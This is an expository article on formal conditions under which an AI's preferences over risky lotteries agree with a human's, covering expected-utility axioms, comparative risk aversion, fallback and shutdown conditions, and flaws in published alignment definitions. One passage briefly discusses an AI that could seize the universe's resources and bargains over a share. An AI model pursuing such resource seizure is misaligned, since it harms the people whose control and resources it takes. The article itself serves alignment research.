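# When an AI's preferences over lotteries agree with human preferences: the axioms and what follows from them

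## Lotteries, preferences and the conditions for agreement

Decision theory describes an agent by how it ranks its options. Risky options are called lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with known probabilities that sum to one. When an AI system chooses for a person, the person and the AI each rank the same lotteries, which raises the question of how closely the AI's ranking has to follow the person's. The strictest requirement is that the rankings match on every pair of lotteries. A weaker one is that the AI takes a safe option whenever the person would, a relation that economists study between two people as comparative risk aversion. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human values, have written formal conditions of this kind, and in at least two cases the formula does not match its author's explanation of it.

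Suppose an AI agent manages a person's money and can accept either a sure $30 or a bet that pays $100 or nothing with equal chances. The bet pays $50 on average, so anyone who chooses by average payoff will bet, but most people do not choose this way. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Preferences and Utility*, compares a sure million dollars with a coin toss for two million or nothing, and notes that most people strictly prefer the sure million although the averages are equal. If the person would take the $30 and the AI bets, the AI has taken a risk with the person's money that the person would have refused. If the person would bet and the AI takes the $30, the person misses a chance they wanted. Some of the conditions below treat these two errors alike, and others forbid only the first.

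Larger decisions have the same structure. *Choice under Uncertainty* (Levin, 2006) begins with the questions of how much to save for retirement when future income and investment returns are uncertain, and how firms should set prices.

### Lotteries and the four axioms

Let X be a finite set of outcomes. For the bet above, X can be the set of amounts from $0 to $100 in steps of one cent. A lottery p gives each outcome x a nonnegative probability p(x), and the probabilities sum to one. A sure outcome is a lottery that gives one outcome x with probability one, and x will also denote that lottery. The mixture αp + (1 − α)q means playing lottery p with probability α and lottery q otherwise. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives an example with three outcomes, where mixing (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) with weight 0.6 on the first gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

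A lottery is defined partly by its probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded this theory in 1944, treated these probabilities as objective chances, while many other theorists treat them as degrees of belief. If they are objective chances, the person and the AI agree on the probabilities and can differ only in how they rank the lotteries.

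Write p ≽ q when an agent finds p at least as good as q. This is weak preference. The agent strictly prefers p to q, written p ≻ q, when p ≽ q holds and q ≽ p does not, and is indifferent, written p ∼ q, when both hold. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem rests on four axioms about this relation:

1. Completeness: for any p and q, either p ≽ q or q ≽ p.
2. Transitivity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
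3. Continuity: if p ≻ q ≻ r, then some mixture of p and r is strictly better than q, and some other mixture of p and r is strictly worse.
4. Independence: for any r and any α above 0 and up to 1, p ≽ q holds exactly when αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r.

The textbook defends completeness by arguing that an agent has to act, and that in acting it prefers one option to the other, explicitly or not. It defends transitivity with the money pump, in which an agent with circular preferences pays for a series of trades that leaves it where it started, with less money. Continuity rules out an outcome so bad that no gain could justify even the smallest chance of it. Demski, in an Alignment Forum entry on the theorem, states the axiom as saying that some probability makes a mixture of the best and worst options exactly as good as the middle one. Most of what follows depends on independence, which people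 violate in repeatable ways.

An agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that

p ≽ q if and only if Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x).

The utility function u can be built from the agent's best outcome b and worst outcome w. For each outcome x, the agent is indifferent between x and some mixture of b and w, and u(x) is the probability of b in that mixture. Independence lets one replace every outcome in a lottery with its equivalent mixture without changing the lottery's rank. The result is a single mixture of b and w in which b has probability Σ p(x)u(x), the lottery's expected utility. The agent prefers a higher probability of b, so it ranks lotteries by expected utility. The textbook's risk-averse agent, for instance, is indifferent between a sure half million dollars and a 73% chance of a million with nothing otherwise, so its utility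 for half a million is 0.73 on a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for a million. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) finds it interesting that one number per outcome is enough to fix preferences over uncountably many lotteries.

If a utility function u represents an agent's preferences, so do its positive affine transformations au + c, for any a above zero and any c, and no other functions do. Li gives the example of holidays, where Paris has utility 1, Rome 0.7 and a remote village 0. Doubling these utilities gives 2, 1.4 and 0, while multiplying them by 4 and adding 1 gives 5, 3.8 and 1 (Li mistakenly prints 3.5 for Rome). Neither change affects the agent's choices. Because the zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, comparing the utilities of two agents can be misleading. For example, requiring the AI to value every outcome at least as highly as the human does puts no constraint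 on its preferences, since adding a large enough constant to the AI's utilities meets the requirement without changing any of its choices.

We can compare agents by their certainty equivalents. The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure outcome that an agent finds exactly as good as the lottery. Suppose the person in the opening example has utility √x for x dollars. The bet then has expected utility ½ · 10 + ½ · 0 = 5, and √25 = 5, so its certainty equivalent is $25. This person prefers a sure $30 to the bet, but prefers the bet to a sure $20. For an AI whose utility is x, the same bet has a certainty equivalent of $50. For an AI whose utility is the fourth root of x, it is $6.25. The textbook's risk-averse agent takes a sure $300,000 over an even chance of a million dollars or nothing, but prefers that gamble to a sure $275,000, so its certainty equivalent is between $275,000 and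 $300,000.

Certainty equivalents require a fine scale of outcomes. If the outcomes are amounts of money in cents, they exist up to rounding. But if X contains only a car, a holiday and a sum of cash, none of the three may be exactly as good as a lottery over them. By continuity, the lottery is still exactly as good as some mixture of the best and worst outcomes, so the conditions below use preferences instead of certainty equivalents.

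### The conditions

The symbol ≽ᴴ denotes the human's weak preference, and ≽ᴬ denotes the AI's. Strict preference (≻) and indifference (∼) take the same superscripts. In the table, p and q are any lotteries, x is any sure outcome, and f is one designated option.

| Pairs | One-way, weak | One-way, strict | Two-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | p ≽ᴴ q ⇒ p ≽ᴬ q | p ≻ᴴ q ⇒ p ≻ᴬ q | p ≽ᴴ q ⇔ p ≽ᴬ q |
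| Safe option | x ≽ᴴ p ⇒ x ≽ᴬ p | x ≻ᴴ p ⇒ x ≻ᴬ p | x ≽ᴴ p ⇔ x ≽ᴬ p |
| Fallback | f ≽ᴴ p ⇒ f ≽ᴬ p | f ≻ᴴ p ⇒ f ≻ᴬ p | f ≽ᴴ p ⇔ f ≽ᴬ p |

Under the two-way condition on all pairs, or full agreement, the AI ranks every pair of lotteries exactly as the human does. One-way agreement on all pairs requires only that whenever the human finds one lottery at least as good as another, the AI does too. The safe-option condition limits this requirement to pairs in which the human finds a sure outcome at least as good as a lottery. The fallback condition limits it further, to a single option such as shutdown or the status quo.

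The two AIs from the last example show the difference between the one-way and two-way conditions. The dollar-counting AI breaks the safe-option condition at $30, where the human prefers the sure money and the AI prefers the bet. The fourth-root AI meets the condition everywhere, because its certainty equivalent is never above the human's. For these utilities, certainty equivalents are power means, of order ½ for the human and ¼ for the AI, and a power mean never falls as its order rises. If the sure amount is $10, however, the human bets, because the bet's certainty equivalent is $25 for the human, while the fourth-root AI takes the $10, because its certainty equivalent is $6.25. The one-way condition permits this over-caution, but the two-way condition does not.

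### Which conditions imply which

Every two-way condition implies the weak one-way condition in its row. Within each column, agreement on all pairs implies the safe-option condition, which implies the fallback condition if the fallback is a sure outcome. Shutdown may not be a sure outcome. If nobody knows what will follow when the AI stops, then stopping is a lottery, and only agreement on all pairs covers it.

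None of these implications holds in reverse. The fourth-root AI meets the one-way safe-option condition but fails one-way agreement on all pairs, because the human prefers the bet to a sure $10 and the AI prefers the sure $10. For the fallback condition, let f be $0, the result of declining every offer. The human and the dollar-counting AI each find $0 at least as good as a lottery only when that lottery is itself a sure $0. That AI therefore meets even the two-way fallback condition, but it bets when the human prefers the $30.

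One-way agreement on all pairs looks like a loose requirement. Under expected utility it is not loose at all. Let u and v be the utilities of the human and the AI, let b and w be the human's best and worst outcomes, and suppose the human does not find them equally good. Scale u to run from 0 to 1. A tie for the human means weak preference in both directions, so under the weak condition the AI must have a tie there as well. The human is indifferent between x and the mixture of b and w with weight u(x) on b. So, then, is the AI, which gives

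v(x) = v(w) + u(x)(v(b) − v(w)).

This is an affine function of u. Its slope, v(b) − v(w), cannot be negative, because the human prefers b to w, so the AI cannot prefer w to b. If the slope is positive, the two rankings are identical by the uniqueness part of the theorem. If it is zero, the AI is indifferent between all lotteries. The result is the one-person case of a theorem about groups by the economist John Harsanyi, with the human as the group's only member and the AI's ranking as the group's. *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism* lists among its assumptions that every individual and the group obey the axioms, and that the group is indifferent whenever every individual is.

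An AI that is somewhat more cautious than the person it serves therefore cannot satisfy one-way agreement on all pairs of lotteries, unless it is indifferent between them all. It can still satisfy the safe-option condition, as the fourth-root AI does.

### Weak and strict versions

The AI that cares about nothing is indifferent between all outcomes, but it still counts as an agent under the theory. It has u = 0 for every outcome, and the textbook's proof of the utility theorem treats it as a separate case. Since p ≽ᴬ q holds for every pair of lotteries, this AI meets every weak one-way condition, whatever the human prefers. It therefore satisfies the whole first column of the table, even though it chooses between the $30 and the bet by alphabetical order.

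The strict versions exclude the indifferent AI, because if the human strictly prefers $30 to the bet, the AI must too. The strict fallback condition excludes it only if the human finds at least one lottery strictly worse than f. With f at $0 there is no such lottery, so the condition places no constraint on the AI. The two-way conditions also exclude the indifferent AI if the human strictly prefers some lottery to the safe option in question.

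Strict conditions place no demand on the AI where the human is indifferent, so for agents in general neither the strict nor the weak version implies the other. Under expected utility, the strict version nearly implies the weak one. Suppose the AI meets the strict safe-option condition, the human is indifferent between $25 and the bet, and the AI strictly prefers the bet. If the chance of winning drops slightly, from 0.5 to 0.499, the human strictly prefers the $25, so the AI must as well. But the AI preferred the original bet by some margin of expected utility, and a small enough drop in the chance of winning will not use up that margin. So the AI cannot have strictly preferred the original bet. The same argument works for every sure outcome except the human's worst, where the lottery cannot be made any worse. When the condition covers all pairs of lotteries, this exception disappears, because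 one can improve one lottery instead of worsening the other. For a human with at least one strict preference, strict one-way agreement on all pairs therefore implies weak agreement, and since it also rules out an AI that is indifferent between all lotteries, it amounts to full agreement.

The weak fallback condition is easiest to use in its contrapositive form. If the AI strictly prefers a lottery p to the fallback f, then f ≽ᴬ p is false. By the condition, f ≽ᴴ p is then false too, so p ≻ᴴ f by completeness. An AI that meets the condition therefore strictly prefers a lottery to the fallback only when the human does. For example, if the $30 in the opening choice is the fallback, the AI can strictly prefer the bet only if the human it acts for also strictly prefers it.

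The words "by strict preference" matter because an AI that is indifferent between f and p can pick p without breaking the weak condition, even if the human strictly prefers f. A rule that the AI stays with the fallback when tied fixes this. The strict condition needs no such rule. Its contrapositive is that p ≽ᴬ f implies p ≽ᴴ f, so the AI never leaves the fallback against the human's strict preference, however it breaks ties. Both arguments assume that the human's preferences are complete. If the human cannot compare f with p, the first argument shows only that the human does not find f at least as good as p.

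### A definition that forbids what its author allows

In *Prioritization Consequences of "Formally Stating the AI Alignment Problem"*, Worley (2018) announced a formal statement of alignment, which appeared on the forum LessWrong. Worley first rejects the requirement that the AI and humanity have identical utility functions, because humanity may not have consistent preferences and an AI will probably have preferences about matters to which people are indifferent, such as details of its own implementation that don't affect its behaviour. Worley also drops the idea that the AI should value everything at least as highly as humanity does, because the two scales are not comparable.

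The prose version of the replacement has three parts. The AI prefers x to y if the human does. If the human has no preference between them, the AI may prefer either. If the human prefers y to x, the AI must not prefer x to y. The formula that follows, in the notation above, is u(x) ≤ u(y) implies v(x) ≤ v(y) for all choices x and y.

This is the weak one-way condition, and it misses the prose on two counts. When the human is indifferent, u(x) ≤ u(y) and u(y) ≤ u(x) both hold, so v(x) = v(y), and the AI has lost the freedom to break the tie that Worley had just granted it. Meanwhile a constant v passes the test, so the AI need not prefer x when the human does. Worley's second version replaces utilities with preference orderings, to allow for people who have no utility function, and keeps the weak relation on both sides, so both faults come along. (The later versions turn to how well the AI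 and the human know each other's preferences.)

The strict condition, that u(x) < u(y) implies v(x) < v(y), matches the prose description and works for a plain list of outcomes. It no longer works once the choices include lotteries and both parties maximise expected utility. Suppose the human is indifferent between two formats for an AI's memory, and the AI prefers the first. If the first format then carries a one-in-a-billion chance of losing $100 of the human's money, the human strictly prefers the second, so the AI must too. The same holds at one in a trillion and at every smaller chance. An AI that prefers the first format by any fixed margin will violate the condition once the chance is small enough. It can keep its preference only if that preference never outweighs anything the human cares about, however slight. That would violate continuity, so Worley's tie-breaking, though reasonable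 to want, is incompatible with expected utility.

### The alignment structure in the Lean proof

Li's paper proves the utility theorem in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. One of its applications is a definition of an AI with "aligned preferences". The definition requires the AI's preferences to obey the axioms and represents human preferences by a relation that need not obey them. It also imposes two conditions, one about safety and one about deference.

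The safety clause requires that if a lottery p gives positive probability to a catastrophic outcome, then there exists a lottery q with q ≽ᴬ p. But q can be p itself, because every lottery is at least as good as itself, which Li's paper proves as a lemma. Every AI with complete preferences therefore satisfies the clause, including one whose favourite outcome is the catastrophe. Li's claim that the clause "ensures the AI will avoid choices that risk catastrophic outcomes" is therefore false.

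Replacing ≽ with ≻ helps only a little. Under expected utility, the strict clause fails exactly when some catastrophic outcome is among the AI's most preferred outcomes. Otherwise the clause holds, because the AI prefers getting its best outcome for certain to any lottery that risks catastrophe. For example, an AI that assigns utility 1 to its favourite outcome, 0.99 to catastrophe and 0 to an ordinary day satisfies the strict clause, but it will choose certain catastrophe over an ordinary day. The clause also does not require the better lottery q to be available when the AI has to choose.

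*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) characterises preferences that do put safety first. Such an agent ranks lotteries by their probability of safety and compares expected utility, given safety, only when those probabilities are equal. It therefore accepts no added chance of catastrophe, however large the gain. Its preferences violate continuity, so they cannot be represented by a single number.

The deference clause is meant to make the AI's preferences follow the human's. Li writes that if humans prefer p to r whenever they prefer q to r, for all r, then the AI should prefer p to q. When human preferences are complete and transitive, the premise holds exactly when p ≽ᴴ q, so this is weak one-way agreement on all pairs. The code reverses the premise, requiring that humans prefer q to r whenever they prefer p to r, for all r. This makes q at least as good as p for the human, but the conclusion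 is still that the AI prefers p to q. An AI that satisfies the clause as printed in the code therefore weakly prefers whatever the human ranks lower. Lean can't catch the reversal, because the reversed clause is a valid definition and Lean checks only whether conclusions follow from definitions.

Li's axioms, as printed, also rule out all strict preferences. The continuity axiom starts from p ≽ q ≽ r with p ≻ r, instead of the usual p ≻ q ≻ r, and requires some mixture of p and r, with positive weight on each, to be strictly better than q. When q is p, this mixture must be strictly better than p, but independence makes every such mixture strictly worse than p, as Li's paper itself proves. The utility theorem still holds with the usual continuity axiom, which does not have this defect. But taken literally, Li's definition of aligned preferences fits only an AI that is indifferent between all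 lotteries, and that AI satisfies the safety clause and, in either direction, the deference clause.

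## Choosing between sure outcomes and gambles under expected utility

Economists have used the safe-option condition since the 1960s to say when one person is more cautious than another. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) describe "proxy agents", AIs that replicate their users' attitudes to risk, and "off-the-shelf tools", whose attitudes the developer sets or tightly constrains. The safe-option condition falls between the two, because it lets an AI differ from its user only by being more cautious.

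The standard definition of "more risk-averse" comes from Menahem Yaari (1969). *Outside options and risk attitude* (Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer, 2025) states it for outcomes of any kind. One agent is more risk-averse than another if it meets both the weak and the strict safe-option conditions, with the other agent in the human's place. So if the AI is more risk-averse than the human, the human would accept a gamble in place of a sure outcome whenever the AI would.

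### The theorem and its proof

Let u be the human's utility function and v the AI's. If both maximise expected utility, the weak safe-option condition holds exactly when v(x) = φ(u(x)) for every outcome x, where φ is a weakly increasing concave function. A function is concave if its graph never lies below the straight line between two of its points, so each further unit of human utility adds no more to the AI's utility than the one before.

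Economists call this Pratt's theorem and nearly always state it in terms of money. Curello and colleagues point out that it holds for any outcomes, and give a full proof because they had not found one in the literature.

One direction is short. Suppose v = φ(u) and the human weakly prefers a sure outcome x to a lottery p, so that u(x) ≥ Σ p(y)u(y). Then

v(x) = φ(u(x)) ≥ φ(Σ p(y)u(y)) ≥ Σ p(y)φ(u(y)) = Σ p(y)v(y).

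The first inequality holds because φ never falls. The second holds because a concave function of an average is at least as large as the average of the function (Jensen's inequality). So the AI weakly prefers x as well.

For the other direction, suppose the condition holds. A sure outcome is a lottery, so we can take p to be a sure outcome y. Then u(x) ≥ u(y) implies v(x) ≥ v(y). As with one-way agreement on all pairs, it follows that the AI is indifferent between x and y whenever the human is. The AI's utility therefore depends only on the human's and never falls as the human's rises.

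Now take three outcomes with u(x) < u(y) < u(z), and consider a lottery that gives z with probability λ and x otherwise. Choose λ = (u(y) − u(x))/(u(z) − u(x)), which makes the lottery's expected utility for the human exactly u(y). The human is indifferent, so in particular weakly prefers y, and the condition makes the AI weakly prefer y too:

v(y) ≥ (1 − λ)v(x) + λv(z).

If we plot each outcome as a point, with human utility on the horizontal axis and AI utility on the vertical axis, the inequality means that the point for y lies on or above the line between the points for x and z. This holds for every such triple, so joining neighbouring points with straight lines gives a concave curve, φ.

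When an AI and its user rank three outcomes in the same order, and both give the worst utility 0 and the best utility 1, the theorem requires only that the AI give the middle one at least as high a utility as the user does. In an example from Clatterbuck and colleagues, Nate and Kate both prefer restaurant A to restaurant B, but they have only an even chance of a table at A and are sure of one at B. Nate tries A and Kate chooses B. Going without dinner has utility 0 and A has utility 1, so B's utility is at most ½ for Nate and at least ½ for Kate. If those utilities are 0.4 and 0.6, an assistant with Kate's utilities meets the condition when it acts for Nate, but an assistant with Nate's utilities doesn't meet it when it acts for Kate.

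Clatterbuck and colleagues say instead that the two diners, Nate and Kate, value the restaurants equally but differ in a separate attitude to risk, and that expected utility leaves this attitude out. The disagreement is mostly about the word "utility". In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, the numbers 0.4 and 0.6 come from each diner's choices among lotteries, so they already include the diner's attitude to risk.

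Under Yaari's definition, φ must be strictly increasing over the utility levels that outcomes have. The weak condition alone allows φ to be flat, but only at the top, because a concave function that never falls cannot start rising again once it has stopped. An AI may therefore be indifferent between $50 and $100, provided it is indifferent among all amounts from $50 up. If it is indifferent between $0 and one cent, it must be indifferent among all amounts.

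### Agreement about sure outcomes

The first step of the proof concerns only sure outcomes. Suppose an AI books hotels, and its user would rather pay $60 to stay in the centre than $40 to stay at the edge of town. If the AI strictly prefers the cheaper hotel, it breaks the condition, and making it more cautious about gambles won't fix this.

This requirement is easy to overlook when outcomes are amounts of money, because almost everyone prefers more to less. It matters when outcomes have several dimensions. Richard Kihlstrom and Leonard Mirman showed in 1974 that the risk aversion of two people who consume several goods can be compared only if they rank the sure bundles identically. The more risk-averse person's utility is then an increasing concave function of the other's. If they rank some pair of bundles in opposite ways, each refuses a sure bundle that the other would take, so neither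 is more risk-averse.

An AI can therefore be risk-averse in the ordinary sense and still fail the condition. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AIs to prefer $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing, so that people can make deals with them. If a risk-neutral AI has an even chance of seizing the universe's resources, it will cooperate only if offered more than half of them. An AI with utility √x for a share x would accept anything above a quarter, because √¼ = ½, the expected utility of the gamble. But an AI that wants those resources for itself ranks some sure outcomes in the opposite order from the people it bargains with, so it fails the condition however risk-averse it is.

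### Arrow–Pratt coefficients

For money, we can check the theorem without finding φ. *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* (Pratt, 1964) introduced a local measure of caution that Kenneth Arrow also developed. This measure, the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, is −u″(x)/u′(x) for a utility function u at x dollars. The second derivative measures how fast the value of an extra dollar is changing. Crawford (1991) explains in *Arrow-Pratt Characterization of Comparative Risk Aversion* that the second derivative can't serve as the measure by itself because it changes when the utility scale changes. Dividing by u′ cancels that arbitrary scale.

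If u and v are twice differentiable with positive first derivatives, then v is an increasing concave function of u exactly when

−v″(x)/v′(x) ≥ −u″(x)/u′(x) for every x.

Differentiating v(x) = φ(u(x)) shows that the slope of φ at u(x) is v′(x)/u′(x), so φ is concave exactly when this ratio never rises as x rises. The derivative of the ratio's logarithm is v″/v′ − u″/u′, which is zero or negative exactly when the AI's coefficient, −v″/v′, is at least the human's, −u″/u′.

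The condition also holds exactly when, for every lottery, the AI's certainty equivalent is no higher than the human's. Curello and colleagues trace this equivalence to Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya, who proved it in 1934 as a fact about averages, without mentioning choice.

The table applies these tests to a human with utility √x, who faces an even chance of winning a prize or nothing.

| Utility of x dollars | Arrow–Pratt coefficient | Certainty equivalent, $100 prize | Certainty equivalent, $1 prize | Meets the condition |
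|---|---|---|---|---|
| √x (human) | 1/(2x) | $25 | $0.25 | |
| x^(1/4) | 3/(4x) | $6.25 | $0.06 | yes |
| x | 0 | $50 | $0.50 | no |
| ln(1 + x) | 1/(1 + x) | $9.05 | $0.41 | no |

The fourth-root AI passes because its utility, x^(1/4), is the square root of √x, and the square root is a concave function. The risk-neutral AI's utility, x, is the square of √x, so it fails because squaring is convex.

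The logarithmic AI is much more cautious than the human about the $100 prize, but its coefficient of risk aversion is higher than the human's only above $1. Below $1 it is less risk-averse. For example, it would choose an even chance of a dollar over a sure 30 cents, while the human would take the 30 cents. For an even chance of M dollars, the human's certainty equivalent is M/4 and the AI's is √(1 + M) − 1. These are equal when M is $8, and the AI's is lower for larger prizes, so a developer who tests only even chances of more than $8 will never see the AI gamble where the human would take the sure amount. Tests with large prizes can reveal this problem if the odds are long. A 1% chance of $100 is worth one cent to the human and 4.7 cents to the AI.

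HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* defines an agent's risk premium as the most income the agent would give up to be rid of a risk, which equals the average payoff minus the certainty equivalent. For a small gamble, the premium is roughly half the agent's risk-aversion coefficient times the variance. At $50 the human's coefficient is 0.01, so the human would pay about half a cent to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing a dollar. The fourth-root AI would pay about three quarters of a cent. The approximation is poor for large gambles. For the $100 bet it gives the human a premium of $12.50, when the true premium is $25. Comparing two agents by their coefficients doesn't rely on this approximation. If the AI's coefficient is at least the human's at every amount, its premium is at least the human's on every gamble, which is the link between small and large gambles that Pratt's title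 refers to.

If the AI's utility function is chosen for its convenient formula, the AI may have to be very cautious to meet the condition. *Neilson's Weak vs. Strong Loss Aversion* (2026) notes that the coefficient is constant only for exponential utility functions. The human's coefficient, 1/(2x), grows without limit as x approaches zero, so no constant is high enough if amounts can be arbitrarily small. If amounts come in whole cents, the constant must be at least about 88 per dollar to pass the three-outcome test at 0, 1 and 2 cents. An AI with that constant would prefer one cent to an even chance of $100.

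### When neither option is certain

The condition covers only choices in which one option is certain, but it has consequences for some other choices. Crawford includes an investment problem among the equivalent statements of the theorem. Two agents with concave utilities divide their wealth between a safe asset and a risky one with a higher average return, and the more risk-averse agent never puts more into the risky asset than the other does. Suppose each has $100, and the risky asset is equally likely to triple the money invested in it or lose it all. The human with utility √x invests $50 in it, and the AI with fourth-root utility invests about $34.

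Crawford warns that this result can fail when initial wealth is uncertain. Suppose the human will end up with $1 with probability ½, and otherwise with $36 or $100, each equally likely. An insurer offers to replace the uncertain $36 or $100 with $68 for 30 cents, payable in every case. The human's expected utility is 4.53 with the insurance and 4.50 without it, so the human buys it. The fourth-root AI's expected utility is 1.892 with the insurance and 1.903 without it, so the AI declines. The AI is more cautious in Yaari's sense, but that caution makes it reluctant to give up 30 cents when it may have only a dollar.

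Random variation in choice can also make the more risk-averse of two agents more likely to choose the riskier lottery, as *Risk Aversion Reversals* (2026) proves. This happens for some lotteries unless a positive multiple of the more risk-averse agent's utility, minus the other agent's utility, is concave. The fourth-root AI meets this further requirement for amounts up to $100, with a multiple of 5.

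Even when the probabilities are unknown, an agent can rule out an option if some random mixture of other options is better in every possible case. *The comparative statics of dominance* (Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer, 2025) proves that making the agent more risk-averse never adds to the options it can rule out this way. Suppose bet A pays $100 if it rains and nothing otherwise, bet B pays $100 if it stays dry and nothing otherwise, and option C pays $20 whatever the weather. With square-root utility, the human gets an expected utility of 5 in either weather from tossing a coin between A and B, against 4.47 from C, and so rules C out. With fourth-root utility, the AI gets 1.58 from the coin toss and 2.11 from C, so it keeps C. An AI that is more risk-averse than the human by Yaari's definition keeps every option the human would keep, and sometimes others.

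### An AI with the human's utility and less to lose

An AI with the same utility function as a human can still take risks that the human would refuse, if it escapes the bad results. Curello and colleagues model an agent that sees how its gamble turned out and can then switch to an outside option. They cite Adam Smith's 1776 remark that limited liability draws people into ventures they would never enter with their whole fortune at risk.

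Suppose the AI has utility √x and can always take $25 instead of the outcome it gets. Its effective utility is √x or 5, whichever is larger. The $100 bet then has an expected utility of ½ · 5 + ½ · 10 = 7.5, the same as a sure $56.25. The human's certainty equivalent is still $25, so the AI will refuse a sure $50 in place of the bet that the human would take. An AI that maximises a reward with a floor has a utility of the same shape, even without an outside option.

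Curello and colleagues prove that gaining an outside option always makes an agent less risk-averse, and that an outside option could explain any decrease in risk aversion. Choices alone therefore cannot distinguish an AI that tolerates risk from a cautious one whose outside option protects it from losses.

### No limit on caution

The condition allows the AI to be far more cautious than the human. An AI whose utility is the nth root of x meets the condition for any n ≥ 2, and its certainty equivalent for the $100 bet is 100/2ⁿ dollars. This is about 10 cents when n is 10 and approaches zero as n grows.

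In the extreme case, the AI gives $0 utility 0 and every other amount utility 1. As a function of the human's utility, the AI's utility rises once and then stays flat, so it is concave and the AI meets the weak condition. The AI's preferences depend only on the probability of $0, the human's worst outcome, so it chooses one cent for certain over a 99.99% chance of $100. If we add a tiny multiple of √x to its utility, the AI also meets the strict condition and still chooses the cent.

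Less extreme AIs can also be absurdly cautious about large stakes. According to *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, this follows from even slight caution about modest stakes, whatever the concave utility function. Suppose an agent with such a utility function refuses an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11, at every level of wealth. Winning adds at least 11 times the value of an extra dollar after a win, and losing takes away at most 10 times the value of an extra dollar after a loss. Since the agent refuses the bet, an extra dollar must be worth at most 10/11 as much after a win as after a loss, when the agent would be $21 poorer.

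The same reduction applies to every further $21 of wealth. The total utility of all possible gains is therefore less than 21 · (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 231 times the utility of a dollar now. Losing $231 lowers utility by at least that much, so the agent refuses a gamble with equal chances of losing $231 and gaining any amount, however large.

The safe-option condition can force this result on an AI. Suppose a person refuses the $10 bet at every level of wealth but would accept an even chance of losing $231 or gaining a million dollars. That person does not maximise expected utility with a concave utility function. An AI that does, and that meets the condition for this person, must refuse the $10 bet at every level of wealth, and so must also refuse the larger bet.

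## One designated fallback option

The safe-option condition can require extreme caution because it applies to every sure outcome. The fallback condition applies to a single option, such as shutdown, the status quo or doing nothing. Under expected utility, it restricts how the AI scales outcomes better than the fallback relative to worse ones.

Let f be the fallback. The zero of a utility scale is arbitrary, so we can set u(f) = v(f) = 0, where u is the human's utility function and v is the AI's. Each agent then prefers a lottery to the fallback exactly when the lottery's expected utility for that agent is above zero. The weak fallback condition is therefore that, for every lottery p, if Σ p(x)u(x) ≤ 0, then Σ p(x)v(x) ≤ 0.

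### The characterisation

With finitely many outcomes, the condition holds exactly when there is a number λ ≥ 0 such that

v(x) ≤ λu(x) for every outcome x.

Such a λ is enough because multiplying each inequality by p(x) and adding them up shows that the AI's expected utility for p is at most λ times the human's. So if the human's expected utility is zero or negative, the AI's is too.

The other direction uses Farkas' lemma. Suppose that every solution of a finite list of inequalities of the form a₁p₁ + … + aₙpₙ ≤ 0 also satisfies one more inequality of this form. By the lemma, the extra inequality is then a sum of nonnegative multiples of those on the list.

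Here the unknowns are the probabilities p(x). The list contains Σ p(x)u(x) ≤ 0 and, for each outcome x, −p(x) ≤ 0. It can omit the requirement that probabilities sum to one, because multiplying them all by a positive number changes no signs. Under the fallback condition, every solution of the list also satisfies Σ p(x)v(x) ≤ 0. By the lemma, there are numbers λ ≥ 0 and m(x) ≥ 0 with v(x) = λu(x) − m(x), so v(x) ≤ λu(x). With several people, the same lemma gives one multiplier per person.

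The number λ also sets a lower bound on the human's gain. If λ is positive and the AI's expected utility is G units higher under a lottery than under the fallback, the human's is at least G/λ units higher. If λ is zero, the AI finds nothing better than the fallback. The strict condition requires λ to be positive if the human finds some outcome worse than the fallback.

The result can fail with infinitely many outcomes. Suppose the outcomes are all amounts of money from $0 to $100, the fallback is $0, and the human's utility for $x is x while the AI's is √x. The condition holds because the human prefers every other lottery to the fallback. But no λ works, since √x is greater than λx for small enough positive x.

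### The ratio test

We can check for a suitable λ by dividing the AI's utility for each outcome by the human's. We call an outcome good if the human prefers it to the fallback, and bad if the human prefers the fallback. For a good outcome, v(x) ≤ λu(x) requires λ to be at least v(x)/u(x). For a bad outcome, u(x) is negative, so dividing by it reverses the inequality and λ must be at most v(x)/u(x).

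The AI therefore meets the condition exactly when two things are true. It prefers an outcome to the fallback only if the human does, and its ratio for a good outcome never exceeds its ratio for a bad one.

Suppose an AI can treat a patient or shut down. The table gives the utilities that the human, a cautious AI and a reckless AI assign to the possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Human | Cautious AI | Ratio | Reckless AI | Ratio |
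|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cure | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Minor help | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Shutdown | 0 | 0 | | 0 | |
| Harm | −10 | −20 | 2 | −1 | 0.1 |

The cautious AI satisfies the condition with any λ from 1 to 2. It will risk harm for a cure only if the chance of a cure is above 20/21, while the human only needs a chance above 1/2. But the AI prefers minor help to a cure. It even prefers a gamble with a 90% chance of minor help and a 10% chance of harm, which it values at 2.5, to a certain cure, which it values at 1. The human values the gamble at 3.5 and the cure at 10. The human prefers both to shutdown, so the condition doesn't stop the AI from choosing the worse one.

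The reckless AI ranks all four outcomes as the human does, but it fails because its ratio is 1 for a cure and 0.1 for harm. It accepts a gamble between a cure and harm whenever the chance of a cure is above 1/11. When that chance is 20%, the gamble is worth 1.2 to the AI and −6 to the human.

A developer who knows the human's utilities doesn't have to test every lottery. Each pair of a good and a bad outcome has one mixture that the human finds exactly as good as the fallback. If the AI weakly prefers the fallback to each of these mixtures, and to each sure outcome that the human does not prefer to the fallback, it meets the condition for all lotteries. The treatment example requires three tests: an even chance of cure or harm, a two-thirds chance of minor help and a one-third chance of harm, and certain harm.

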